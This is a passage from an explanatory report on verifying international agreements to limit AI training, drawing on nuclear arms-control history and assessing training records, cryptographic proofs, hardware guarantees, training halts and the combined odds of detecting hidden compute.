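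*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that no agreement could hold back a particular ability forever by limiting computing. Its more modest aim for verification is to keep the newest and most expensive models under observation while governments prepare for others to build them. To gain more time, the parties could limit the production of AI chips and the large experiments that lead to better training methods. Chip production would be easier to check, because the factories are few and enormous, while many useful experiments fit in a single rack.

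## How has nuclear arms control dealt with undeclared activity?

Nuclear inspectors have been dealing with undeclared sites for more than thirty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants and stores in states that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons. A supplement to the IAEA Bulletin (1999) defines the inspectors' task as verifying the correctness and completeness of what a state declares. A monitored data centre has to pass the same two tests. If a state truthfully declares 50 kilograms of enriched uranium at a laboratory but has another 30 in a cave, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

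For about two decades, the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct, much as a financial auditor would. Plant operators recorded the material that came in and went out, the state reported the totals, and inspectors counted, weighed and sampled the material to see whether the figures matched. Seals and cameras covered the time between visits. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points in each plant. According to the IAEA Bulletin, this system "tacitly assumed" that the state had declared everything. However, the states' agreements with the IAEA required them to declare all their nuclear material, and the drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a state reported.

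### How Iraq passed its inspections

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre, twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) recalls that the facilities they checked took up little more than a quarter of the site. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

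The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons-usable material and sent inspectors to search for it. The first team quickly found most of the declared uranium. Iraqi staff helped to measure it and pointed out the pits in farmland where they had buried reactor fuel during the bombing. But in other parts of Tuwaitha, the inspectors found burned records and buildings emptied of equipment. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the electricity supply was far larger than that work required.

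Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first team had left. The discs were magnets for an enrichment method that the United States had used in the 1940s and later abandoned. A second team followed the magnets to a military camp, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The team arrived at the next camp without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

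A clean record at Tuwaitha was therefore almost no evidence about the rest of Iraq, just as valid proofs of inference are almost no evidence about an unreported data centre. Inspectors still needed to watch the declared material. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* describes a crash plan to take enriched uranium that was under IAEA safeguards and make one or two weapons from it. Inspectors visited months apart, so they might have discovered the theft too late.

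No peacetime agreement is likely to give inspectors the powers they had in Iraq in 1991. A speaker in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, called those powers "dream conditions for verification".

### Looking for what a state leaves out

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state can choose to accept. States that accept it must report on their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, so a state can no longer restrict them to part of it. They may also ask to visit other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency. According to the US nuclear security agency, NNSA (2020), the notice period is 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site.

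The IAEA also changed how it uses evidence. Its analysts work from a list of every known way to turn uranium ore into weapons material, including the equipment and supplies each would need. They compare a state's declaration with this list and with trade reports, published information and samples. Inspectors collect samples by wiping surfaces with cloths, which a laboratory then searches for tiny particles. In Iran, uranium particles pointed to undeclared work at three sites. According to the IAEA, Iran gave no credible explanation and tried to clean up the sites, but the agency still concluded that they had been part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The evidence had survived for well over a decade, but it was found too late to stop the work.

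The IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities if it has evaluated all the information it has about the state and found "no evidence to the contrary". This is a judgement, and its reliability depends on how well the agency has searched. The agency is cautious about making it. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 of them. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

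North Korea was an early case of a state refusing access. In 1992 inspectors' findings didn't match its first declaration. The IAEA's board demanded access to two more sites in February 1993, and when North Korea refused, the board reported it to the Security Council. Treating the refusal as a breach gave other states grounds to act without first proving what was at the sites. But it did not reveal what was there, and in 1999 the IAEA still could not settle the matter.

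These rules were written for states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty, including the United States and China, only offer the IAEA some or all of their civilian facilities to choose from. An agreement against unapproved AI training would need complete declarations from the United States and China, which the nuclear system has never required of them. The agreements between Washington and Moscow are better precedents for such declarations.

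### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect tests in the air, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. Western negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how American and Soviet proposals for the number of yearly inspections changed. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20, enough to check one in five of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. It later considered 8 to 10 sufficient, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3. By early 1963 the official positions were 7 for the United States and 3 for the Soviet Union.

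There was also a misunderstanding over a conversation held without an interpreter. The Soviet side believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten, only two of which had to be in areas without earthquakes.

A quota of 20 that covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, their chances of visiting the site of a secret test would have been:

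| Inspections a year | If one tremor in 100 was a test | If five were tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

Real inspectors would have done better than this by picking the most suspicious tremors. But the arithmetic doesn't establish that seven inspections are adequate and three are not. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) argues that each figure reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

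Some of the American doubts also had a poor technical basis. Burr and Montford note that new data had made underground tests seem harder to distinguish from earthquakes than experts had thought in 1958, but that this turned out to be wrong. In 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that advances in seismology made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

Khrushchev had a different worry, writing in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The three governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which they could detect without entering one another's territory.

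The partial ban sharply reduced radioactive fallout, which was one of its main purposes. It didn't stop weapons development, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and made them routine. A similarly partial limit on AI training would probably also shift development to whatever the limit still allowed, without stopping it.

### An X-ray machine at a factory gate

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles put each side's inspectors on the other's territory. It abolished that class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk that had assembled SS-20s was still allowed to make a larger, longer-range missile, and the United States wanted to be sure that no banned missile left the plant disguised as a permitted one.

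About 30 Americans therefore lived at the factory gate, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Americans also built CargoScan, an X-ray system for imaging railcars that carried missiles, to check for the second stage of an SS-20. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes how Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, argued that delays in building CargoScan showed the agreement could not be verified.

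The Americans declared the system ready in February 1990, but the Soviet side objected to its settings and worried about what the powerful X-ray might reveal. After talks, the two sides changed the equipment and procedures. The Federation of American Scientists reports that these changes met the Soviet concerns without weakening the check, and that the system was scanning railcars by the end of March.

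CargoScan could show only whether a railcar contained a banned missile, so it could reveal nothing about missiles from another factory. But the two sides also exchanged data on their missiles, watched each other destroy them and inspected former bases. American inspectors carried out 452 inspections in addition to the continuous monitoring at Votkinsk. To make new SS-20s without sending them through the guarded gate, the Soviet Union would have needed a second assembly plant and somewhere to keep the missiles, and it would have risked discovery at each step.

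Proofs of inference could similarly block the easiest way to train without approval, which is to use chips already in a monitored data centre. How much this helps depends on how hard the next easiest way is. Much of the gate check's value came from how hard it would have been for the Soviet Union to build a second missile factory, whereas a few thousand chips fit in an ordinary server hall.

Verification also did not keep the treaty in force permanently. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* records that the United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019.

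### Checking a warhead without learning its design

An X-ray of a railcar can be limited to showing the size and shape of its contents. Inspecting a nuclear warhead is harder, because almost any measurement good enough to identify it also reveals something about its design. But without a measurement, the owner could hand over a dummy and keep the real weapon.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began work on a system to check material from dismantled warheads. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the main condition was that inspectors must not learn how either country designs or makes its weapons. The usual solution is an information barrier, in which a radiation detector and a small computer sit inside a sealed case. The computer compares the readings with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the case shows only a green or a red light.

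Both sides then have to trust the case. A warhead's owner who supplied the electronics could program them to show green for a dummy, and inspectors who supplied them could hide a memory inside to store the readings. To guard against this, the two sides can build several identical devices, use one chosen at random and let the inspectors take the others apart at home. If the owner had sabotaged one of ten devices, there would be only a 10% chance that the inspectors used it. But random choice does not help if all ten devices contain a chip with the same design flaw, and taking a complex chip apart may not reveal the flaw.

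The safest approach is to use circuits so simple that both sides can examine every part. In the three decades of research Cankaya cites, only circuits of this kind succeeded. They can be enough for inspecting a warhead, because the device only has to compare a few readings with fixed limits. They can't rerun a large language model, which needs chips with tens of billions of transistors, so Cankaya's sealed room contains separate computers.

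### Testing Daley's three warnings

Daley draws three warnings from this history. The access a verifier needs to judge compliance also exposes secrets, better tools for monitoring are also better tools for spying, and politics decides how much verification is enough. Daley's main claim is that in AI these problems feed one another: fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubts, opponents of the agreement use the doubts to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying.

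Khrushchev's memoirs support the warning about access and secrets, but CargoScan suggests that the conflict between them is sometimes manageable. The Soviet Union feared what the X-ray might reveal, but within about two months engineers and diplomats found settings that both sides accepted. Daley calls for something similar in AI, termed filterability: the technology should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected. Daley says it is conjecture whether this can work for AI data centres against a hostile state. It was easier at Votkinsk because the inspectors had only one question about one kind of object.

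The warning about better monitoring is harder to test, because it concerns what AI could infer from years of stored compliance data. A record of chip failures, for example, might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The history of nuclear monitoring is partly evidence against the warning, since better seismology let governments learn more about tests from a distance and reduced the need for inspectors on Soviet soil. The risk also depends on what the verifier stores. Hashes of a data centre's traffic alone would give a future AI little to analyse, far less than power readings, chip counts and site plans would.

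A current dispute supports the warning about politics. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports their claim that China hid it by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the present test ban treaty, confirmed that its instruments recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. They were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which its network can identify a test, and its head said the cause could not be determined from this data alone. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test.

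In 1958 experts expected a network of 170 stations to detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Better instruments have since lowered the threshold to a tenth of that, and governments now argue about explosions too small for the instruments to identify. Similarly, if inspectors became able to find every hidden cluster of 10,000 AI chips, governments would probably start arguing about clusters of 1,000.

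The feedback loop itself fits the history less well, because it implies that the side asking for inspections will keep asking for more. Between 1961 and 1963 the United States lowered its demand from 20 inspections to 7, and the talks still failed because the Soviet Union would not accept even 7. Soviet fear of spying was enough to prevent a deal without growing American demands.

Daley's most practical suggestion is to test methods jointly before governments commit to positions. An international group of seismologists and other experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test ban's monitoring system. AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing. Some joint work has begun, including *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which also draws on past cooperation and calls for the two countries to develop verification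 methods that both can trust.

### Where AI differs from uranium

The IAEA had about 900 facilities under safeguards in 1999 and carried out some 2,200 inspections that year. Few businesses need enriched uranium, but banks, hospitals, film studios and armies all use AI chips, often housed in the same building. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) therefore considers it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and argues that states compete over the inputs to it, such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to counting AI models but a weaker one to counting chips, which are one of those inputs. Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, however, they would not know from that what the chips were being used for.

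A deeper difference is that model weights can be copied. Uranium audits can detect theft because stolen material is missing from the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. Copying also makes a violation harder to remedy. Inspectors shipped Iraq's enriched uranium out of the country and had workers fill laboratory equipment with concrete, but nobody can be sure of having destroyed every copy of a model. Daley points out that detecting a training run after the developer has finished and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning.

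Training also leaves nothing like the uranium particles in Iran. Chips that trained a forbidden model last month look the same as chips that answered customers' questions. The evidence consists mostly of records and the model's weights, and an operator can erase both. Iraq tried to blow up its magnets but failed because the metal was too thick, and it needed a convoy to move them, whereas a model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a memory card. An operator could easily hide it within the 24 hours' notice that inspectors give under the Additional Protocol.

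In other ways, AI is easier to monitor. Iraq bought uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted more while making phosphate fertiliser. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so counting chips from the factory onwards is promising. Large training runs also need a great deal of electricity, and an unexplained electricity supply helped reveal Iraq's site at Tarmiya.

Exact copying also helps inspectors. Two rivals can each run the same weights on the same input and compare the results bit by bit, whereas they can't each take an identical copy of a warhead into their own laboratory. A cryptographic proof can also establish a precise fact about a secret model without any device that both sides have to trust. AI verification may therefore become better than anything nuclear inspectors have had for checking declared work, but it lacks the physical traces they have relied on since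 1991 to detect undeclared work.

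## Should an agreement check training as well as inference?

Inspectors can't tell from a model's weights how much computation went into training it, whereas uranium leaves particles they can find years later. A state can therefore register a model with a false training history, as in the earlier example of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP but declared at 8 × 10²⁴. A verifier needs evidence from the training run itself to catch this.

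### Logging and rerunning a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed collecting this evidence on the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme works like this:

1. Built-in software on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, with the data, the settings and the checkpoints saved along the way.
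3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot they find, the developer has to supply the matching record.
4. The two sides retrain parts of the model from the record and check that this leads to the weights in the snapshot. The inspectors see hashes, so the weights and data stay secret.

Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a stock that inspectors didn't know about.

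The state with the false history would now need a record of an 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP run that ends at the registered weights, and no such run took place. An honest record would also let a register include more detailed conditions. Shavit's examples include whether the training text contained code for cyberattacks and how much of the training was reinforcement learning.

The cost of checking a record depends on how many checkpoints the developer keeps. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights took a million training steps, and each checkpoint takes up 200 gigabytes. A cheating developer has falsified 1% of the run, grouped into whole segments, where a segment is the stretch between two checkpoints. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment, inspectors would need to rerun this much:

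| Developer saves a checkpoint | Storage | Share of the training to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 200 petabytes | 0.03% |
| Every 100 steps | 2 petabytes | 3% |
| Every 1,000 steps | 200 terabytes | 26% |

Real checkpoints are several times larger, because the training program also stores running averages for each weight.

But a developer may need to falsify only one segment. It could record an honest run up to the halfway point, claim that the next segment produced the weights of a much better model it had trained in secret, and record the rest honestly. Inspectors who reran 26% of the segments at random would have only a 26% chance of picking the false one. They should also compare all neighbouring checkpoints, which takes no retraining, and rerun the segments where the weights changed unusually much. The developer could spread the jump over 100 of 1,000 segments to make it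 less obvious, but rerunning about 30 random segments would then have a 95% chance of exposing it.

The starting weights need checking too. If the developer could choose them freely, it could begin the recorded run from a model it had already trained in secret. The starting weights should come from a random seed that the developer can't control.

### Proving which data went in

A proof of training data is a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a set of weights. The developer can commit to the data and its order before training, just as it commits to weights, and inspectors then rerun a segment of training on the committed data. If the rerun is exact, even one undeclared document in that segment will make the resulting weights differ from the developer's.

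If the rerun has to allow for rounding, a developer could train on a little undeclared data without exceeding the tolerance. Inspectors could then check whether a checkpoint predicts a declared document better than similar text it hasn't seen, as models usually do with text they have just trained on. If it doesn't, it probably never trained on that document. This helps to expose false entries in the record but not data that the developer left out, because inspectors can't test for text they don't have.

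With such a proof, a register could exclude models trained on certain material, such as instructions for making pathogens. But the proof doesn't show who or what wrote the training text. A state could train a powerful model at a hidden site, have it write 10 billion tokens, and declare them as part of the training data for an approved run. The record would be correct but would leave out the computation that made the data useful.

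### Progress since 2023

Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems and considered cryptographic proofs far too slow for large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that a different design could make such proofs practical.

In this design, the developer first publishes commitments to the model's architecture, data and starting weights. During training, network taps hash the traffic between machines, and the chips hash some of their intermediate results at every step. An auditor then picks a step, and the developer reruns it from saved weights. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the rerun matches the hashes and that randomly chosen operations are correct. Without the taps, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

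Checking samples takes much less work than checking every operation. An earlier estimate was that proving training with existing methods would take about 500,000 times the original computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, not including the cost of producing the proofs. Most of the increase comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, which added 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The increase would be larger for developers who split single layers across several chips, because repeatable settings currently reduce their bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

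Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept in about 36 months and list thirteen problems to solve. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so even a successful prototype would miss much of what frontier developers now do.

Existing cryptographic proofs of training are much more limited. VeriLoRA, which the same paper describes, took about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. Proving a million such steps at that speed would take about eight years.

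### Chips with built-in guarantees

With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, the chip itself would supply the evidence. In the design that Aarne and Petrie described in 2025, a secure enclosure holds the AI chip and a small guarantee processor, and the device disables itself if someone tampers with it. The processor can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. A register could therefore accept a history signed by the chips that did the training, and the chips could block a run that broke the rules before it started.

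Rival states would both have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving it two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking it if the processors disagree. In their example, this duplication raises the cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Each bloc could also supply its own enclosure, with one inside the other.

Someone could still sabotage the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing one finished device in a thousand, which gives a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. The chance would fall to 27% for 320 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and to 0.5% for five chips, which are enough for a small fine-tuning job. The testers would also have to recognise the sabotage.

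Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and install, and that FlexHEG would take longer because countries would have to agree on the design. They are promoting a rival approach, which may bias their estimate, but the chips already in use are a problem for FlexHEG however long it takes. Adding new software to those chips would not give the same protection because, as MIRI warns, a state might extract their secret keys.

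### One true record and all the other runs

Suppose a company with 30,000 H100s uses 10,000 of them for 17 days to train an approved model. It records the run perfectly, and inspectors rerun every step and get the same numbers. The other 20,000 chips could have trained a forbidden model during those 17 days, or the same 10,000 could have trained one in the next 17 days. Neither would change the record of the approved run.

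Training records therefore supply the missing information about how a registered model was made, but don't show what else a party did. Shavit's scheme uses snapshots to detect other training, because a forbidden run would leave snapshots that match none of the developer's records. If the run used 1% of a company's 100,000 chips for long enough to leave a snapshot on each, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those snapshots.

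Inspectors checking the snapshots could easily miss a short run. The distillation run from the earlier example needed 250 H100s for about 100 minutes. If each chip saved one snapshot a day at a random time, about 17 of the 250 would save one during the run. Inspectors who examined 300 of the company's 100,000 chips would have about a 5% chance of finding any of those 17. More frequent snapshots would help, but would take more storage.

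Snapshots and guarantee processors cannot reveal what happens on chips that lack them. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find those chips. Shavit expected the older chips to limit how small a training run the scheme could detect. An agreement would need other ways to look for hidden sites.

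### Halting training until someone can check it

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It describes how the United States and China might make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would declare its computing infrastructure, and the world would temporarily halt new training runs, probably by allowing monitored computers to do only inference. The plan recommends working on inference checks first and verified training later. Lui cites it as an example of the field's growing interest in inference checks and warns against relying mainly on them, but doesn't argue for rushing into training verification either.

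A full halt makes verification much easier because the parties can close the register of approved models on the day the halt begins. Any model not on the register is then forbidden regardless of its history, so nobody has to examine training records. Inspectors only need to check that monitored machines run the registered weights and don't change them.

Checks of inference are also closer to working than checks of training. Researchers have tested proofs and reruns of inference on real models, while the most detailed plan for verifying frontier training consists largely of estimates. Lui agrees that training is arguably harder to verify, but notes that verifying it would allow some training to continue.

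However, the equipment for an inference-only data centre isn't ready either. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the plan's verification technology will take one to two years. The post's author has recommended grants to organisations working on that technology. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, cites a progress report by Amodo in which 13 of the 17 engineering tasks that the approach needs had not been started or were not on track. One to two years therefore looks optimistic unless the work speeds up a great deal.

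Leaving training verification until later creates a problem when the halt ends, because the register has to reopen and new models will need histories that other states can check. In the scenario in Larsen's *Plan A* (2026), developers resume scaling up their models in January 2030, about a year or less after the deal. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that work on verifying training would take 36 months, so if it began only with the halt, it would end in 2032. The parties would have to extend the halt by two years or accept histories they couldn't check.

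Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, report that the halt could be extended indefinitely if nobody had found out how to make advanced AI safe. But a government that wanted to end the halt could argue that it continued only because nobody had built the tools to end it. This is a good reason to develop both kinds of verification at once, even if inference checks come into use first. Developing both need not double the work, because both need network taps, repeatable arithmetic and trusted machines for reruns. Verifying training also needs faster taps, far more storage and methods for reinforcement learning.

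### The political cost of a halt

A full halt requires much more of companies than an agreement that allows approved training. Anthropic's chief executive opposes a pause, and in the July letter, AI company employees asked only for the ability to pace AI research.

The public may be more willing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. But wanting slower development doesn't necessarily mean wanting all training to stop, and the poll didn't measure opinion in China. The evidence is too thin to show that a halt is politically impossible or that voters would welcome one.

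A halt could also become more dangerous to end the longer it lasts. Larsen relays an objection by Tom Davidson, who compares the computers held back from AI research under Plan A to "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly turn them to training. An inference-only rule lets the stock of chips keep growing while the chips serve customers. At the growth rate used earlier, 2.5 times a year, the stock would be about 16 times as large after three years. Verifying training would not remove this risk, but limiting the number of chips would reduce it. Larsen considers a version of the plan that relies more on limiting computing power.

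### Safety research and fine-tuning during a halt

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, argues that a pause would harm safety research by confining it to GPT-4 or weaker models. It also predicts that research on more powerful AI would move underground and to countries with looser rules. The essay supports both claims with arguments rather than measurements. If a halt began now, researchers could study models much stronger than GPT-4, but still not the more powerful ones that the halt is meant to delay.

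Researchers can test models, study their internal workings and build systems to monitor them without changing any weights. But they can't test a new way of training a model to be honest, because each attempt produces new weights. How much a halt on training would slow safety research is still a matter of opinion. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks researchers can probably work out how to make AI safe, but not in three months. If that is right, a halt could help by giving researchers more time, even if it made their work less efficient.

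A strict inference-only rule would also stop ordinary fine-tuning, such as a hospital adapting a model to its own terminology or a developer correcting a newly discovered flaw. But small fine-tuning jobs are much easier to verify than frontier training. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 25 minutes on one H100. Inspectors could rerun each job in full instead of checking a sample of it, and would need about 17 H100s to rerun a thousand jobs a day.

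An agreement could therefore allow small fine-tuning jobs on designated machines long before anyone can verify a frontier training run. Rerunning a job would show that the developer did what it declared, but not that the new model was safe, since even a small fine-tune can remove a model's safeguards. Each new model would need safety tests before it was added to the register, and testing a thousand models a day would probably be harder than rerunning their training.

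AI Frontiers proposes placing inspectors inside AI companies. These inspectors could enforce detailed limits on training instead of a full halt, and they could ask about the purpose of an experiment as well as its size. Inspections could start before new chips or proofs are ready. But the inspectors would also see research methods that a rival could copy.

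## How would inference checks fit into a wider agreement?

An agreement on AI training would have to combine inference checks with other kinds of evidence, because no single method covers registered models, monitored data centres and hidden chips. To see what each method contributes, imagine that two rival states agree to five rules:

1. Each state runs only models on a shared approved-model register, and starts a large training run only after the other has approved it.
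2. Each declares every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents and lets the other monitor it.
3. Each keeps an inventory of its AI chips, from the factory until their destruction.
4. Either can demand an inspection of a suspect site at 24 hours' notice.
5. When a check fails, both follow a procedure they agreed on beforehand.

| Rule | Main evidence | What inference checks contribute |
|---|---|---|
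| Approved models | Safety tests, training records, proofs and reruns | They show that a recorded output came from a registered model |
| Declared sites | Network taps, capacity accounting, power readings | They confirm the declared work, which the verifier subtracts from the site's capacity |
| Chip inventory | Factory records, serial numbers, random checks of chips | Almost nothing |
| Challenge inspections | Satellite images, electricity data, informants, the visit itself | Nothing, though inspectors who find a model can compare its commitment with the register |
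| Failed checks | Stored traffic, repeated tests, interviews | An exact rerun helps to tell a false record from a faulty test |

The two states also have to decide what a model must do to be added to the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says approval would ideally rest on a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough to build or use. Researchers understand AI safety too poorly for that, so the report uses limits on training computation instead. Cankaya suggests a standard set of tests that a model would have to pass before anyone used it, even inside the company that made it.

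### Which rules need inference checks

Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide a verifier's work into four tasks:

- Check that the declared work took place as declared.
- Check that the declared work obeys the rules.
- Check that known data centres did no undeclared work.
- Check that nobody has undeclared data centres.

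Proofs and reruns of inference cover part of the first task, and training records cover the rest. Baker and colleagues point out that some rules require only this first task. One example is a promise to give another country access to a particular model. A proof of inference is direct evidence that the country is getting the model it was promised. This could help in negotiations, since a state that gives up training its own model may want guaranteed access to someone else's. A promise to share one's best model would be harder to verify, because the proof doesn't rule out that the developer has a better one.

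A cap on how many chips each state may own needs only the fourth task, and inference checks play no part in it.

To verify a ban on unapproved training, the verifier only needs to know that the chips weren't training, not which model answered which customer. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to establish this without checking individual outputs. Cloud companies could report whether their customers' work is training, or the parties could lock chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training. But training methods that need little communication are harder for an outsider to distinguish from other work. Checking the declared inference is therefore a useful safeguard, even if a ban on training doesn't strictly require it.

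### Pushing a cheat towards hidden chips

A state that wants to cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues explain that an agreement's chance of exposing a violation is therefore roughly that of its weakest check. Suppose the verifier has a 10% chance of noticing forbidden training on declared chips and a 79% chance of finding it at a hidden site. The state would use the declared chips, and the verifier would catch it 10% of the time. If taps, reruns and capacity accounting raised the chance at declared sites to 95%, the state would move to the hidden site, and the verifier would catch it 79% of the time.

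In an agreement against secret training, the main value of inference checks is that they help make it too risky to train secretly at declared sites, which would be easier than using a hidden site. They don't help find hidden sites. They also need to be combined with other measures at declared sites, since proofs alone would leave a state free to train on idle chips. Raising the chance of detection at declared sites from 95% to 99.9% would change nothing, because the state would already be avoiding them. The parties would do better to spend the money on looking for hidden sites.

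Training at a hidden site also costs more than using idle time on declared chips, which is nearly free. At the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, 200,000 H100s would cost $6 billion, and the state would have to pay for buildings, power and secrecy as well. The extra cost is trivial for a small violation, since the 320 chips that could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days would cost less than $10 million. Closing off the declared sites therefore hinders a frontier training run far more than a modest one.

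A state could also split the training between declared and hidden chips, keeping each part too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each check at half the threshold for the whole agreement.

### Combining three chances of detection

The 79% in the example comes from three methods. Suppose the chip inventory has a 30% chance of exposing the hidden site before its training run ends, satellite images and electricity data have a 40% chance, and informants have a 50% chance. If the three methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

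1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.21 = 79%

Proofs of inference add nothing directly to this figure, because the declared sites can produce them whether or not the hidden site exists.

But the methods may not fail independently. A state might put the chips on a military base, staff it with a few loyal officers and bribe an official to keep the chips out of the inventory. If such precautions have a 20% chance of defeating all three methods together, and each method's overall chance of success stays the same, the combined chance of success falls to 71%. If the chance of a shared failure is 40%, the combined chance is 58%, not much better than with informants alone.

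An attempt to defeat one verification method can make another more likely to succeed. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre built under water to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience of such work, and employees of the one the state hired might talk. Someone with experience of chip manufacturing also told them that many people at the manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because such changes need several layers of approval. A state that sabotaged the security features in its chips would therefore risk exposure by people who were not involved in the forbidden training.

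### When the risk of detection deters

Cankaya took the idea of a covert adversary from a 2007 cryptography paper, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had mostly designed protocols for parties that follow the rules but try to learn secrets from what they see, or for parties that may do anything. Protocols that protected against the second kind were too slow for most practical uses. Aumann and Lindell argued that many companies and governments fall in between, because they would cheat if they could avoid the embarrassment of being caught.

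A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if it has at least an ε probability of catching any attempt to cheat. In the paper's basic protocol, one side prepares two encrypted copies of a computation, and the other side opens one at random to check it. If one copy is false, the check has a one in two chance of catching it, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. The ten sealed devices for inspecting warheads work the same way.

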